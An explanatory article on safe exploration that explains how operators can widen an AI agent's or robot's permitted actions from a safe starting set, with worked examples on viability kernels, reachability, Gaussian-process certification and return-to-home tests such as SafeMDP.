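# Expanding an AI system's permitted behaviour outward from demonstrated safe operation

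## The problem of widening what an AI system may do

Safe exploration is the study of how an AI system can expand what it does without violating a safety condition in the process. The system starts with a small set of behaviours that its operators know to be safe. It gathers evidence while staying inside that set, and the operators (or an algorithm) widen the set when the evidence supports it. The idea developed in robotics and control engineering, where one bad trial can wreck the machine, but in principle it applies to any system whose permissions expand as it builds a record of safe operation.

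Suppose a software agent pays a company's invoices. For three months it has had a limit of $50 per payment, and its wrong payments have cost the company about $80 a month, which the company can tolerate. Now someone proposes raising the limit to $500. Companies already face decisions like this. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the financial technology company Mercury launched payment cards for AI agents, so that an agent doesn't have to use a human's. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, thinks consumers will have to gain confidence through use before they let agents pay for them.

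People can become more confident than the evidence justifies, though. Three good months of small payments may make the whole office comfortable with $500 payments, but strictly speaking they establish nothing about $500 payments without an assumption connecting large payments to small ones.

### States, actions and margins

Making this precise takes five terms.

- A state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: the account balance, the open invoices, what the agent has already paid this month.
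- An action is what the agent does in a state. It can pay an invoice, hold it, or ask a human.
- A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "pay any invoice under the limit that matches a purchase order, and ask about the rest".
- A constraint is a condition that must hold at every step. Here it is that wrong payments never cost more than $200 in a month.
- The safety margin is a number for how much room remains before the constraint breaks. With losses of $80 a month the margin is $120, and the constraint holds as long as the margin is zero or more.

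Papers write the constraint differently. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, use a function of the state that must stay at or below zero. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use a "safety feature" that must stay above a threshold. Negating the function, or subtracting the threshold from the safety feature, gives a margin.

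The words "at every step" make this requirement stricter than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and only the final policy needs to be good. Yang and colleagues require every intermediate policy to be safe as well. They also rule out halting the system just before something goes wrong, so a run that has started continues until the task is finished. For the invoice agent, this means the company may not find the right limit by overshooting it once and backing off.

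### Safe, certified and permitted

Discussions of an agent's limits often confuse three sets of behaviours. The safe set contains every behaviour that is safe, whether or not anybody knows it. The certified set contains the behaviours that the evidence and assumptions so far prove safe, either with certainty or with a stated probability. The permitted set contains whatever the operators currently let the system do. If the company has evidence that covers payments of up to $110 to known suppliers, but the card still has its $50 limit, the certified set includes payments that the permitted set excludes.

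| Payment | In fact safe | Certified | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 to a known supplier | yes | yes | yes |
| $90 to a known supplier | yes | yes | no |
| $300 to a known supplier | yes | no | no |
| $40 for a trial that turns into a $400 monthly contract | no | no | yes |
| Ten payments of $40 to a known supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed | no | yes | yes |

The company could allow the $90 payment today but hasn't got round to it. The $300 payment would also be harmless, but nobody can know that yet. The trial subscription goes through because the card checks only amounts. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) makes the same point about real cards, that an agent can stay within the spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority.

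The fraud case is the most troubling of the five because the company did everything right by its own standards. Its evidence about known suppliers depended on the assumption that their bank details stay the same, which proved false.

In a sound procedure, the permitted set lies inside the certified set, and the certified set lies inside the safe set. An algorithm can enforce the first condition by construction. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which never tries anything outside the set it has certified. An algorithm alone cannot enforce the second condition, because that depends on whether the assumptions are true of the world. The certified set also should not be expected to grow to match the safe set eventually. Yang and colleagues point out that when their procedure has learned all it can, the zone it has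 explored may still be smaller than the safe zone.

### The space in which expansion happens

The company widens its agent's permissions by raising a single number, the payment limit. This is expansion over settings. Robotics has many examples. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the parameters of a controller for a small four-rotor aircraft. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists rotational drives and legged robots among the later applications. Settings are convenient because trying one does not restrict which one comes next. After a month at $60, the company can go straight to $80 or back to $50.

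States are harder to work with, since a system has to pass through some of them to reach others. Turchetta and colleagues mostly treat safety as a property of states, and their test case is a rover on unknown terrain. That is often too coarse, because paying one invoice may be fine while paying another from an account in the same state would be a disaster. Yang and colleagues therefore work with state-action pairs.

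Even state-action pairs can be too coarse for judging safety. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that safety is a property of whole policies. They give a small counterexample in which two policies take the same first action from the same starting state and later pass through the same state. One can return home with a probability of at least 0.8, while the other is certain to end in a state with no way out. The shared first action therefore can't be judged safe or unsafe on its own, because its safety depends on what the system does afterwards and how often. For example, an invoice agent that sends $40 to a new supplier and waits for the goods takes the same first action as one that sends $40 every hour.

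Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also certify whole policies. They certify that a policy's expected cost over a complete run stays under a threshold. This is a weaker guarantee than a margin that never drops below zero, since a policy can stay under the threshold on average and still exceed it in some runs.

Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that nobody can define or observe the full state of the world in which an AI agent acts when its environment is open, but that the agent's actions can be counted. He proposes that once there is enough evidence that all action sequences of a given length carry very low risk, the agent may take one more action before a human steps in.

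The choice of space determines what counts as a small step. A spending limit of $51 is close to a limit of $50, but in a space that also records who receives the money, a $50 payment to a stranger may be far from a $50 payment to a regular supplier. Two safe regions that are separate in one space may be adjacent in another.

### Why a safe start and a prior assumption are unavoidable

Every method in this field starts with a safe seed, which is the initial set of permitted behaviours, and an assumption about how safety varies from one behaviour to the next. Neither comes from the method's own trials.

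With neither assumption, the agent cannot safely make even its first payment, because any payment might be harmful and the agent can only find out by making it. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions and note that one would not even know where to start.

A seed of actions known to be safe lets the agent start, but gives it no basis for going further. Two companies could have identical records of payments up to $50. At one, larger payments work the same way. At the other, a bug in the accounting software drops the decimal point in any amount above $50, so the supplier receives a hundred times too much. Even a million more payments of $50 or less would not show which company has the bug. Ruling it out, or at least limiting its effect, requires something other than data.

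Yang and colleagues prove this. They describe what the operator knows as an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A behaviour is certified only if everything in its set is acceptable. Once the permitted zone is as large as the model allows, it can grow only if the set of possible outcomes shrinks for some behaviour outside the zone. Because all the data come from inside, shrinking that set requires an assumption about how outcomes outside the zone relate to those inside it. They assume continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. This is the usual choice, though a known physical formula with a few unknown constants could also work.

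Moldovan and Abbeel allowed uncertainties about different parts of the environment to be correlated. Learning algorithms usually treated these uncertainties as independent to keep the computation simple, but under independence a good record in one place is no evidence about any other place.

The seed can come from a person's judgement, old data or a simulator. Vignola and colleagues derive theirs from a prior model with a known bound on its error. Their method requires at least one policy that stays safe, with some margin, in every version of the environment that the bound allows. However, someone must still justify the bound. More than a decade of work has not removed the need for a seed. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still assumes a non-empty set of safe starting parameters.

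The most common form of the smoothness assumption is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast a quantity can change with distance. Suppose the company is sure that each extra dollar on the limit costs at most $2 of monthly margin. The margin at a limit of $50 is $120, so the limit can rise by 120 / 2 = $60 before the margin could run out, which certifies limits up to $110. If the true figure is $4 per dollar, the margin is only sure to last up to a limit of $80, and the certificate is invalid between $80 and $110. A cautious guess of $10 would be safe but of little use, since it certifies limits only up to $62. To approve $500 in one step, the company would have to know that each extra dollar costs no more than about 27 cents.

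A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. The uncertainty is small near a measurement and grows with distance from it. Suppose that before collecting any data, the company expects a margin of zero at every limit, give or take $100 (one standard deviation). It also expects the correlation between the margins at two limits to fade over a distance of about $50, following a standard bell-shaped curve. It then measures a margin of exactly $120 at the $50 limit. The model now predicts a margin of $118, give or take $20, at a limit of $60, and $73, give or take $80, at a limit of $100. If the company requires the margin to be positive even two standard deviations below the prediction, it can accept the $60 limit, where that lower value is $78, but must refuse the $100 limit, where it is minus $87.

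The Lipschitz bound of $2 would have certified that $100 limit from the same measurement. A certified set always depends on an assumption. With a Gaussian process, the assumption is easier to overlook because it is in the formula for how the link between points fades with distance.

According to Osogami, declaring a new behaviour acceptable because it resembles an old one means choosing a set of things already known to be safe, a measure of distance, and a distance that still counts as close. His own example shows that the choice of measure matters. If distance is the difference in length between two sequences of actions, any two sequences of the same length are at distance zero, and a Lipschitz assumption would imply that they are equally safe, which is plainly false. He concedes that his assumptions need empirical checking and do not hold for every set of actions. They would fail, for example,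 for an agent that could launch a nuclear weapon with a single action.

### Where the ideas come from

The mathematics of keeping a system within bounds predates the machine learning work on the problem. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, date their subject to 1976, when it began as a mathematical translation of the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became a rule that allows several possible futures from each state, and necessity became the requirement that the state never leave a given set. One of their first illustrations has two starting points inside that set. From one, every possible future eventually leaves it. From the other, at least one future stays inside forever, which puts that point in what the theory calls the viability kernel. Both points satisfy the constraint at the start, so checking the constraint only at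 the present state would not tell them apart.

Viability theory assumes the rule of motion is known, but machine learning researchers have also studied systems that must discover it. Moldovan and Abbeel drew on how people learn safely. A novice flying a model helicopter lifts it slightly off the ground and lands it right away, and a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift out of it. They defined safety as the ability to return home with a chosen probability, and showed that deciding whether any policy meets that standard is in general NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for all cases.

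SafeOpt, in 2015, left out movement between states, which allowed stronger guarantees. Sui and colleagues tested it on film recommendations and on electrical spinal cord stimulation for patients with spinal injuries, where a bad setting hurts the patient. A year later, Turchetta and colleagues restored movement with an algorithm that enters a new state only if it can get there safely and return. Work in 2026 includes new theory on how far exploration can go, new algorithms running on real robots, and a review of ten years of controller tuning.

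## The viability kernel, or the states from which safety can be kept

Suppose the invoice agent accepts the $40 trial subscription and the company cannot cancel the $400 monthly contract that follows. The constraint still holds today, but next month's wrong payments will exceed $200 whatever the agent does. To keep the agent out of such positions, a permission rule has to check whether an action would take it outside the viability kernel, rather than check today's margin.

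Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, defines the viability kernel of a set as all the points from which at least one solution to the equation of motion stays in the set forever. His lecture notes omit control for simplicity, but the definition carries over to a system that chooses its actions. Here h(s) is the safety margin in state s, and f(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a. A state s belongs to the kernel if some policy, starting from s, keeps h at or above zero forever.

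A state is in the viability kernel if at least one future from it satisfies the constraint forever. If a state satisfies the constraint but lies outside the kernel, every future from it breaks the constraint after some finite time. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a controller can't avoid entering such states just by refusing each step that leads straight into failure, because it may reach a state where every step does.

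### A car and a wall

A car is d units from a wall and has speed v. At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 (never below 0), and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The safety margin is d, so the car may touch the wall but not go through it.

Braking at every step is the driver's best choice, because any other choice leaves the car closer to the wall and moving faster. A car braking from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 units before it stops, so the car's state is viable exactly when d is at least v(v − 1)/2.

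Suppose two cars are moving towards a wall at speed 3. The first starts 3 units away (d = 3). It slows to 2 and moves to d = 1, slows to 1 and moves to d = 0, and then stops against the wall. The second starts at d = 2. It slows to 2 and reaches the wall still moving, so the next step takes it to d = −1. The second car cannot avoid crashing from its starting margin of 2, although a car parked against the wall is safe with a margin of 0.

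Many of a system's states can lie outside the viability kernel. In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) computed the kernel for miniature race cars on a track 37 centimetres wide. In their simplified model of the car, only about 35% of the combinations of position, heading and speed on the track were viable.

### Computing the kernel by deletion

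The braking formula relies on knowing the best action in advance, but a general method does not. It starts with every state that satisfies the constraint, deletes each state from which no action leads to a remaining state, and repeats until a round deletes nothing.

If the car's speed is at most 5 and its distance at most 10, 66 states satisfy the constraint. The table gives the smallest distance at each speed from which the car can stay safe.

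| | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 | v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| After round 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Round 1 deletes the 10 states that crash on the next step, such as (d=0, v=2). Round 2 deletes six more, including (d=2, v=3), whose best action leads to (d=0, v=2). Round 3 deletes three more, and round 4 deletes one. Round 5 deletes nothing, and the 46 remaining states are the ones the formula predicts.

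A set is a fixed point of the procedure if a round leaves it unchanged, which means that every state in the set has an action that keeps the system in the set. There are many fixed points, including the empty set and the set of states in which the car is parked. The deletion procedure always ends at the greatest fixed point that satisfies the constraint. Any such fixed point D lies inside the starting set. Each state in D has an action that leads back into D, so the next round cannot delete any of D while all of D remains. D therefore survives every round and lies inside the final set, which is itself a fixed point.

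The greatest fixed point is also the kernel. From any state in it, the system can take an action that stays inside, and can keep doing so forever. Conversely, each state on an endless safe path has a next state on that path, so no round deletes it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes a proof of the greatest-fixed-point result for finite sets in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For continuous states, the rounds may never end, and their limit equals the kernel only under technical conditions, such as a closed constraint set.

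Stopping the procedure early is dangerous. The states left after n rounds are those from which the car can last n more steps, so until the last round the set still contains states from which a crash is unavoidable. For example, the state with speed 5 and 9 units to go remains after three rounds, but a car in that state will hit the wall by the fourth step whatever it does.

The kernel can also be approximated from below, using sets it contains. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) describes the kernel as the union of all sets in which every state has an action that keeps the system in the set. Any one of these sets, such as the set of states in which a car is parked, is a safe underestimate of the kernel. Safe exploration has to start from such an underestimate because its permitted set must never be too large, even temporarily.

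### Which version a permission rule needs

Aubin calls a set viable if at least one solution from each starting state in it stays inside, and invariant if all of them do. For the car, no set of starting states is invariant, because the driver can always accelerate into the wall.

The phrase "backward reachable set of failure" has the same ambiguity. It can mean all the states from which failure is possible, which include the state of every car, however far away. It can also mean only the states from which the driver cannot avoid failure, which are exactly the states outside the kernel. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) uses the second meaning when it describes the kernel as the complement of this set.

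#### Actions

A permission rule allows or forbids actions, so designing one requires knowing which actions preserve viability. An action is viable in a state if the next state lies in the kernel. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, compute all viable state-action pairs by alternately trimming a list of pairs and a list of states. They remove each pair that leads to a state no longer listed, then each state that has no pairs left, and repeat until the list of states stops changing.

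At speed 3, braking is viable from at least 3 units away, holding the speed from at least 6, and accelerating from at least 10. If the driver can use only viable actions, every future that this rule allows is safe. The driver also always has an allowed action, because each state in the kernel has at least one viable action.

In *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, Kalisiak and van de Panne built such a rule for a user steering a simulated car. It passes the user's command through if the next state is viable and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe command. Intervening only at the last moment produces severe corrections, so they also developed a version that looks several steps ahead and corrects the steering earlier and more gently.

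#### Disturbances

Now suppose the road is wet and a moving car may slide one extra unit at any step. Braking from speed 3 can then take 3 units on the first step and 2 on the second, so the car needs 5 units of room instead of 3. A robust kernel contains only the states from which the system can stay safe under every disturbance in a given range. If the model is uncertain, the range can include every outcome the model allows.

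Whether a state is viable can depend on whether the system knows the disturbance when it acts. For example, a driver reaches a fork when a rock is about to fall on one of the two roads. The state is viable if the driver can see which road the rock will hit, but not if the driver has to choose first. Liniger and Lygeros use the discriminating kernel, which assumes that the controller knows the current disturbance. The related leadership kernel assumes that the controller must commit before it knows.

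#### Chance and finite horizons

When disturbances have no upper limit, there may be no state that stays safe forever. Suppose that even the best policy has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step. It has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps and about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, and if it runs forever it is practically certain to fail.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) therefore defines a kernel with a time limit, T, and an error rate, δ. A state is viable if some policy has a probability of at least 1 − δ of avoiding failure for T steps.

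The time limit causes the same problem as stopping early. With T = 3 and no randomness, a rule would accept the car with 9 units to go at speed 5. After one step of braking, the car has 5 units left at speed 4 and can stay safe for only two more steps, so the rule allows no action. One remedy is to make T cover the whole task, and another is to accept only plans that end in a state known to be viable forever, such as a parked car.

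Operators approve an action before they know how it will turn out, so a permission rule needs the state-action version of the leadership kernel. It should allow an action only if, from every possible next state, the system can stay safe by choosing each action without knowing the next disturbance. If the disturbances are unbounded, the closest substitute is the probabilistic version, with T at least as long as the permission lasts. The operators then have to accept a stated chance of failure.

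### The kernel as a value function

Operators often want to know how much safety margin remains, as well as whether a state is in the viability kernel. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the differential equation it solves in continuous time, gives each state s a value V(s). This is the smallest margin the system will have from s onward if it acts to make that minimum as large as possible.

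The formula follows from splitting the future into now and later. The smallest margin over a whole future is either the present margin or the smallest one after that, whichever is lower. The system can no longer change the present margin, but it can choose the action that makes the rest as good as possible. So

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

If V(s) is zero or more, the state is viable. If V(s) is negative, the system has already failed or cannot avoid failing. For the car, V = d − v(v − 1)/2, where the calculation lets the car continue past the wall. At speed 3, the value is 0 at distance 3. At distance 2 it is −1, even though the present margin is 2. At distance 5 it is 2, so a car that brakes from there stops two units short of the wall.

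The same formula can include disturbances. Taking the minimum over disturbances inside the maximum over actions means the system must choose its action before seeing the disturbance, as in the leadership kernel. Reversing the order lets it see the disturbance first.

The equation alone doesn't determine V. If every state's margin is above −100, a function equal to −100 everywhere also solves it, and under that solution no state is safe. Starting from V = h and applying the right-hand side repeatedly avoids this problem. After n rounds, the states with non-negative values are exactly those that survive n rounds of deletion. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) shows more generally that if the starting function overestimates which states are safe, the standard algorithm converges to a value function whose non-negative states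 form the kernel.

### Why grids stop working

A computer can't go through infinitely many positions and speeds, so the standard methods divide the state space into a grid. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) sketches the best-known one, due to Patrick Saint-Pierre. His method applies the deletion procedure to the grid points and finishes in a finite number of rounds. Its result approaches the true kernel as the grid spacing and time step shrink towards zero.

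*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* warns that a kernel computed on a grid may label unsafe states as safe. This can happen at any finite grid spacing. For example, a car 2.6 units from the wall at speed 3 needs 3 units to stop, but its state rounds to the viable grid point (d=3, v=3). Liniger and Lygeros solve this by treating the rounding error as a disturbance. A Lipschitz constant for the car's motion bounds how much this error can change the next state, and the discriminating kernel then covers every state in the cell around a viable grid point.

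The amount of computation is much harder to reduce. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points, four give 100 million, and 17 give 10 to the power of 34. Liniger and Lygeros cut their car model from six state variables to four. Even so, their coarser grid had 65.5 million points, spaced 4 centimetres apart on the 37-centimetre track. The ordinary kernel took about five hours to compute on that grid, and the discriminating kernel on a finer grid of 157 million points took more than four and a half days.

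In simulation, the planner without a kernel averaged 8.77 seconds per lap and left the track on 10 of 10,000 time steps. With the ordinary kernel on the finer grid, it averaged 8.39 seconds and left the track on three. The median planning time fell from 44 milliseconds to under one, because the planner no longer spent time on routes that would inevitably leave the track. The remaining violations are consistent with the theory, because the kernel was computed for the planner's simplified model and the simulated car followed a more detailed one.

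### Learning viability from data

Deletion also requires a model of how the system moves, which is often missing. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, learned viability by trial and error instead. Their safety measure is the number of viable actions available in a state, or the total volume of those actions if actions are continuous, so it is 0 in a doomed state. For the car at speed 3, it would be 1 at a distance of 3 units, 2 at 6 units and 3 at 10.

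Their algorithm tries an action and scores it by the state that follows. The score is zero if the system has failed, and otherwise it is the current estimate of the safety measure in the new state. A Gaussian process extends each result to similar states and actions. In the finite case, they prove that unlimited random sampling drives the estimates for all unviable actions to zero. The proof follows the order of the deletion rounds, with the estimates becoming correct first for states one step from failure, then for states two steps away.

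Heim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated hovering spaceship and a simple model of a running leg. It came close to the true set of viable actions after 250 samples for the spaceship and 500 for the leg. About 8% of the samples in each test ended in failure, or roughly 20 crashes and 40 falls. They offer no guarantee until learning has converged and recommend the method where failures are costly but not critical, which rules it out for permissions where even one failure is unacceptable. In their small illustrative version of the spaceship, the ship can hover forever at one height but can't climb back from it, so a system may be unable to return from a viable state.

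A simpler approach is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the system fails. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues proved that any penalty above some finite size makes the best policy for the penalised problem both safe and optimal for the original, constrained problem. That size can be very large if the system can keep running long after failure has become unavoidable, because reinforcement learning usually discounts the future. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, a crash 50 steps away carries about half a percent of its full penalty.

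*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) adds an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices over many actions. A parameter called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. A safe policy can choose only viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of their number. For the car at speed 3, this limit is 0 at a distance of 3 units, where it has to brake, and ln 3, or about 1.1, at 10 units. The bonus therefore draws the policy towards states with more viable actions, and the kernel does not have to be computed.

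Because of the bonus, the resulting policy gives every action some probability, including those that lead to failure, so it is never strictly safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty pushes the probability of each such action below any chosen level. It also makes the most likely action in each viable state safe, so the operators can deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because a strong enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

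They then trained a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot at various temperatures, without noise, and tested each policy over 100 episodes with random noise added to its actions. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood more noise but were less useful. The pendulum earned its reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover, and at higher temperatures it stayed closer to upright. The robot hopped more slowly, and in some cases it learned to stand still. The link between entropy and robustness rests on these experiments and an informal argument, since the theorems don't cover it.

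Neither the penalty nor the entropy bonus prevents failures during training, which is what stepwise expansion demands. Eisele and colleagues take on that problem with a method called Dyna-SAuR. It repeats a cycle:

1. Seven neural networks learn to predict the next state from existing data. Where their predictions disagree, the method treats the model as uncertain.
2. A safety filter trains entirely inside the learned model. It learns to avoid failures and also to avoid entering the uncertain region.
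3. A control policy acts in the actual environment through the filter, which replaces any action it judges unviable with the nearest one it allows.
4. The new data improve the networks. The uncertain region shrinks, and the next filter can allow more.

This is stepwise expansion with a learned kernel. The system stays in states from which it can avoid both failure and situations it knows too little about, and its experience there enlarges the set of such states.

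Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with 10 training runs per task. In the first, a cart has to carry a balanced pole to a target near the end of its track. The second, Walker, uses a two-legged robot with 17 state variables, far too many to cover with a grid. The robot fails if its body rises too high, so jumping with too much upward speed makes failure unavoidable before the body reaches the height limit. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods they compared it with, and on the cart task it failed at most once per run. Among the safety-oriented methods, it earned the highest reward on the cart task and matched the best on Walker. A method with no safety mechanism earned more on both.

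The failure counts exclude any failures during the collection of the initial data. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 steps of experience on the cart and 4 million on Walker before it could train its first filter. A stabilising controller gathered these data without safety constraints and with random actions deliberately mixed in. The comparison is fair because the other methods received as much experience before the count began. But a system that must never fail would have to get its initial data some other way, such as from old logs that cover enough different actions.

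The filter is also only as reliable as the model's uncertainty estimates. Eisele and colleagues checked these estimates on the cart by comparing predictions with true outcomes over two slices of the state space. For the first five models, every prediction in the region marked as certain was accurate, and the models were also accurate well beyond it. On Walker, the reward started high and then stopped improving, which they take as a sign that their method does not yet expand the certain region efficiently in high-dimensional spaces.

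## Reaching a new state and being able to return from it

A system inside the viability kernel can always avoid failure, but it can still get stuck in a state it can't leave. This is a serious problem during expansion, because the system can then no longer collect evidence in the rest of its permitted set. Before operators allow a new state, they therefore need to know that the system can reach it through safe states and also return from it.

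The return requirement goes back to Moldovan and Abbeel, who objected that most exploration algorithms assumed the environment was ergodic, meaning that the system can eventually get from any state to any other. Every mistake in such an environment is reversible, so the system is free to try everything. The assumption fails for most physical machines, since a helicopter that has crashed, for example, can't fly back to where it started.

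### The tests in SafeMDP

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, assumes that the system knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. Let P be the permitted set, and let Q be all the states that the evidence so far classifies as safe, including some that the system has never visited. Two operations use the map of actions:

- Reach(P) is P plus every state that a single action leads to from P. Repeating the operation gives the forward reachable set of P, which is everywhere the system can get to from P.
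- Ret(Q, P) is P plus every state from which the system can get to P without leaving Q. To compute it, start with P, add each state in Q that has an action leading into the set, and repeat until nothing changes.

The new permitted set is the overlap of Q, Reach(P) and Ret(Q, P).

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with six rooms, and its permitted set is rooms A and B, which an ordinary door connects. All the other doors are one-way: B to C, C to D, D to A, B to E, and F to A. Room E has no exit, but it has a charger, and the robot could stay there safely forever. All six rooms are in fact safe, but the first measurements do not establish whether D is safe.

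| Round | Q | Reach(P) | Ret(Q, P) | New permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, E, F | A, B, C, E | A, B, F | A, B |
| 2 | all six | A, B, C, E | A, B, C, D, F | A, B, C |
| 3 | all six | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, F | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | all six | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, F | A, B, C, D |

In round 1 the evidence already shows that C is safe, and a door leads there, but the only way back is through D, which has not yet been shown to be safe. The robot therefore has to stay in A and B and take more measurements. Once these show that D is safe, C also passes the return test, and the robot may enter it. Its return route then depends on a room it has never visited. If the evidence about D is wrong, the robot will have to stay in C or enter an unsafe room.

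Room F is never added to the permitted set because no door leads to it from inside the building, and Room E is never added because the robot could not come back from it.

The robot can get from any permitted room to any other, even though most of the doors are one-way. To go from C to B, for example, it passes through D and A. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the permitted set always has this property if the seed does. Each new state has a safe route back to the previous permitted set, from there to the one before, and eventually to the seed. The reachability test ensures that there are also safe routes from the seed out to each new state.

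### One-way doors

Room E is in the viability kernel, but the return rule excludes it. If the robot can stay in the seed indefinitely, every returnable state is also viable, because the robot can go back to the seed and remain there.

The difference can be large. The car in the braking example has no reverse gear, so its distance from the wall never increases. If its seed is the single state of being parked 10 units away, it can never move under the return rule, although it could drive right up to the wall and stop safely.

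The return rule lets the system keep exploring. SafeMDP identifies the permitted states whose measurement might enlarge the permitted set, picks the one with the greatest uncertainty, and sends the system there by the shortest safe path. The next useful measurement may be on the far side of the set, and the return rule guarantees a path to it. The operators can also call the system back if they find a fault or begin to doubt their evidence.

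The drawback of the return rule is that it forbids every irreversible step, including good ones. Suppose the invoice agent could sign a contract for $10 a month that the company can never cancel. Signing is viable because the company could easily afford the payments forever, but the return rule forbids it, and would do so even if the contract saved the company $1,000 a month. If the robot has a delivery for room E, the operators can still send it there as its last step, but they would have to justify that decision by viability.

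The strictness of the rule depends on what the state records. If the invoice agent's state includes every payment it has ever made, the agent can never return to an earlier state after making a payment, so the rule forbids all payments. If the state includes only this month's payments, the record resets on the first of the month and the agent can return.

### A rover on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using real height data for a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars. The rover did not have this data in advance, and moved one metre at a time in one of four directions. A climb steeper than 30 degrees could damage it. The algorithm used a stricter limit of 25 degrees, which allows a rise of about 47 centimetres per step.

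On a slope, safety depends on the direction of travel, since the rover can go down a bank that it can't climb back up. Safety therefore has to be assessed for each move rather than each place. The method does this by adding an extra state for each action, which the rover passes through when it takes that action. The tests then work unchanged.

The rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill on one side that it could not climb and a crater that it could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 measurements or until its first unsafe move. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater.

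Without the return test, the algorithm soon led the rover to a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, the rover crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random. A version with both tests that ignored whether a measurement could enlarge the permitted set was safe but covered only a small part of the area.

The experiment used confidence intervals of a fixed width, narrower than the safety proof requires, that aim for safety at each measurement separately. The proof requires intervals wide enough to cover the whole run, which would have made the rover very cautious, because every step beyond known ground uses up some of the allowed probability of failure. The researchers also tuned the terrain model to get both safety and reasonable progress. The comparison is good evidence that a rover needs both tests,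 but weaker evidence about how often SafeMDP would fail on other terrain.

### When the way back is uncertain

Checking returnability is easy in SafeMDP because a computer only has to search a known map. Moldovan and Abbeel studied the harder case in which the system is also unsure where its actions lead.

In one definition of safe exploration, the system follows an exploration policy until it is recalled at a random time, for instance because fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level δ if some return policy brings the system home with a probability of at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the system's uncertainty about its environment.

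A single return policy has to work across all the environments the system considers possible. In one counterexample, two maps are equally likely, and the way back from a particular state is up on one map and left on the other. Entering that state is unsafe, even though a return route certainly exists, because the system would not know which route to take.

Their proof that the problem is NP-hard encodes 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, as a route home. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "X is true, or Y is false, or Z is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions. The route has one stage per condition and three rooms per stage, one for each alternative, and the system can leave a room only if that room's alternative is true. The system has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a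 solution. Checking the stages one by one is not enough, because the same variable can control rooms at many stages.

Their algorithm avoids this difficulty by calculating a lower bound on the probability of return. It plans as if the average of all possible environments were the real one, but subtracts a penalty wherever the environments differ. Any policy whose lower bound is high enough is safe, though the algorithm also rejects some safe policies. In their small test worlds, the penalty was twice as large as it needed to be.

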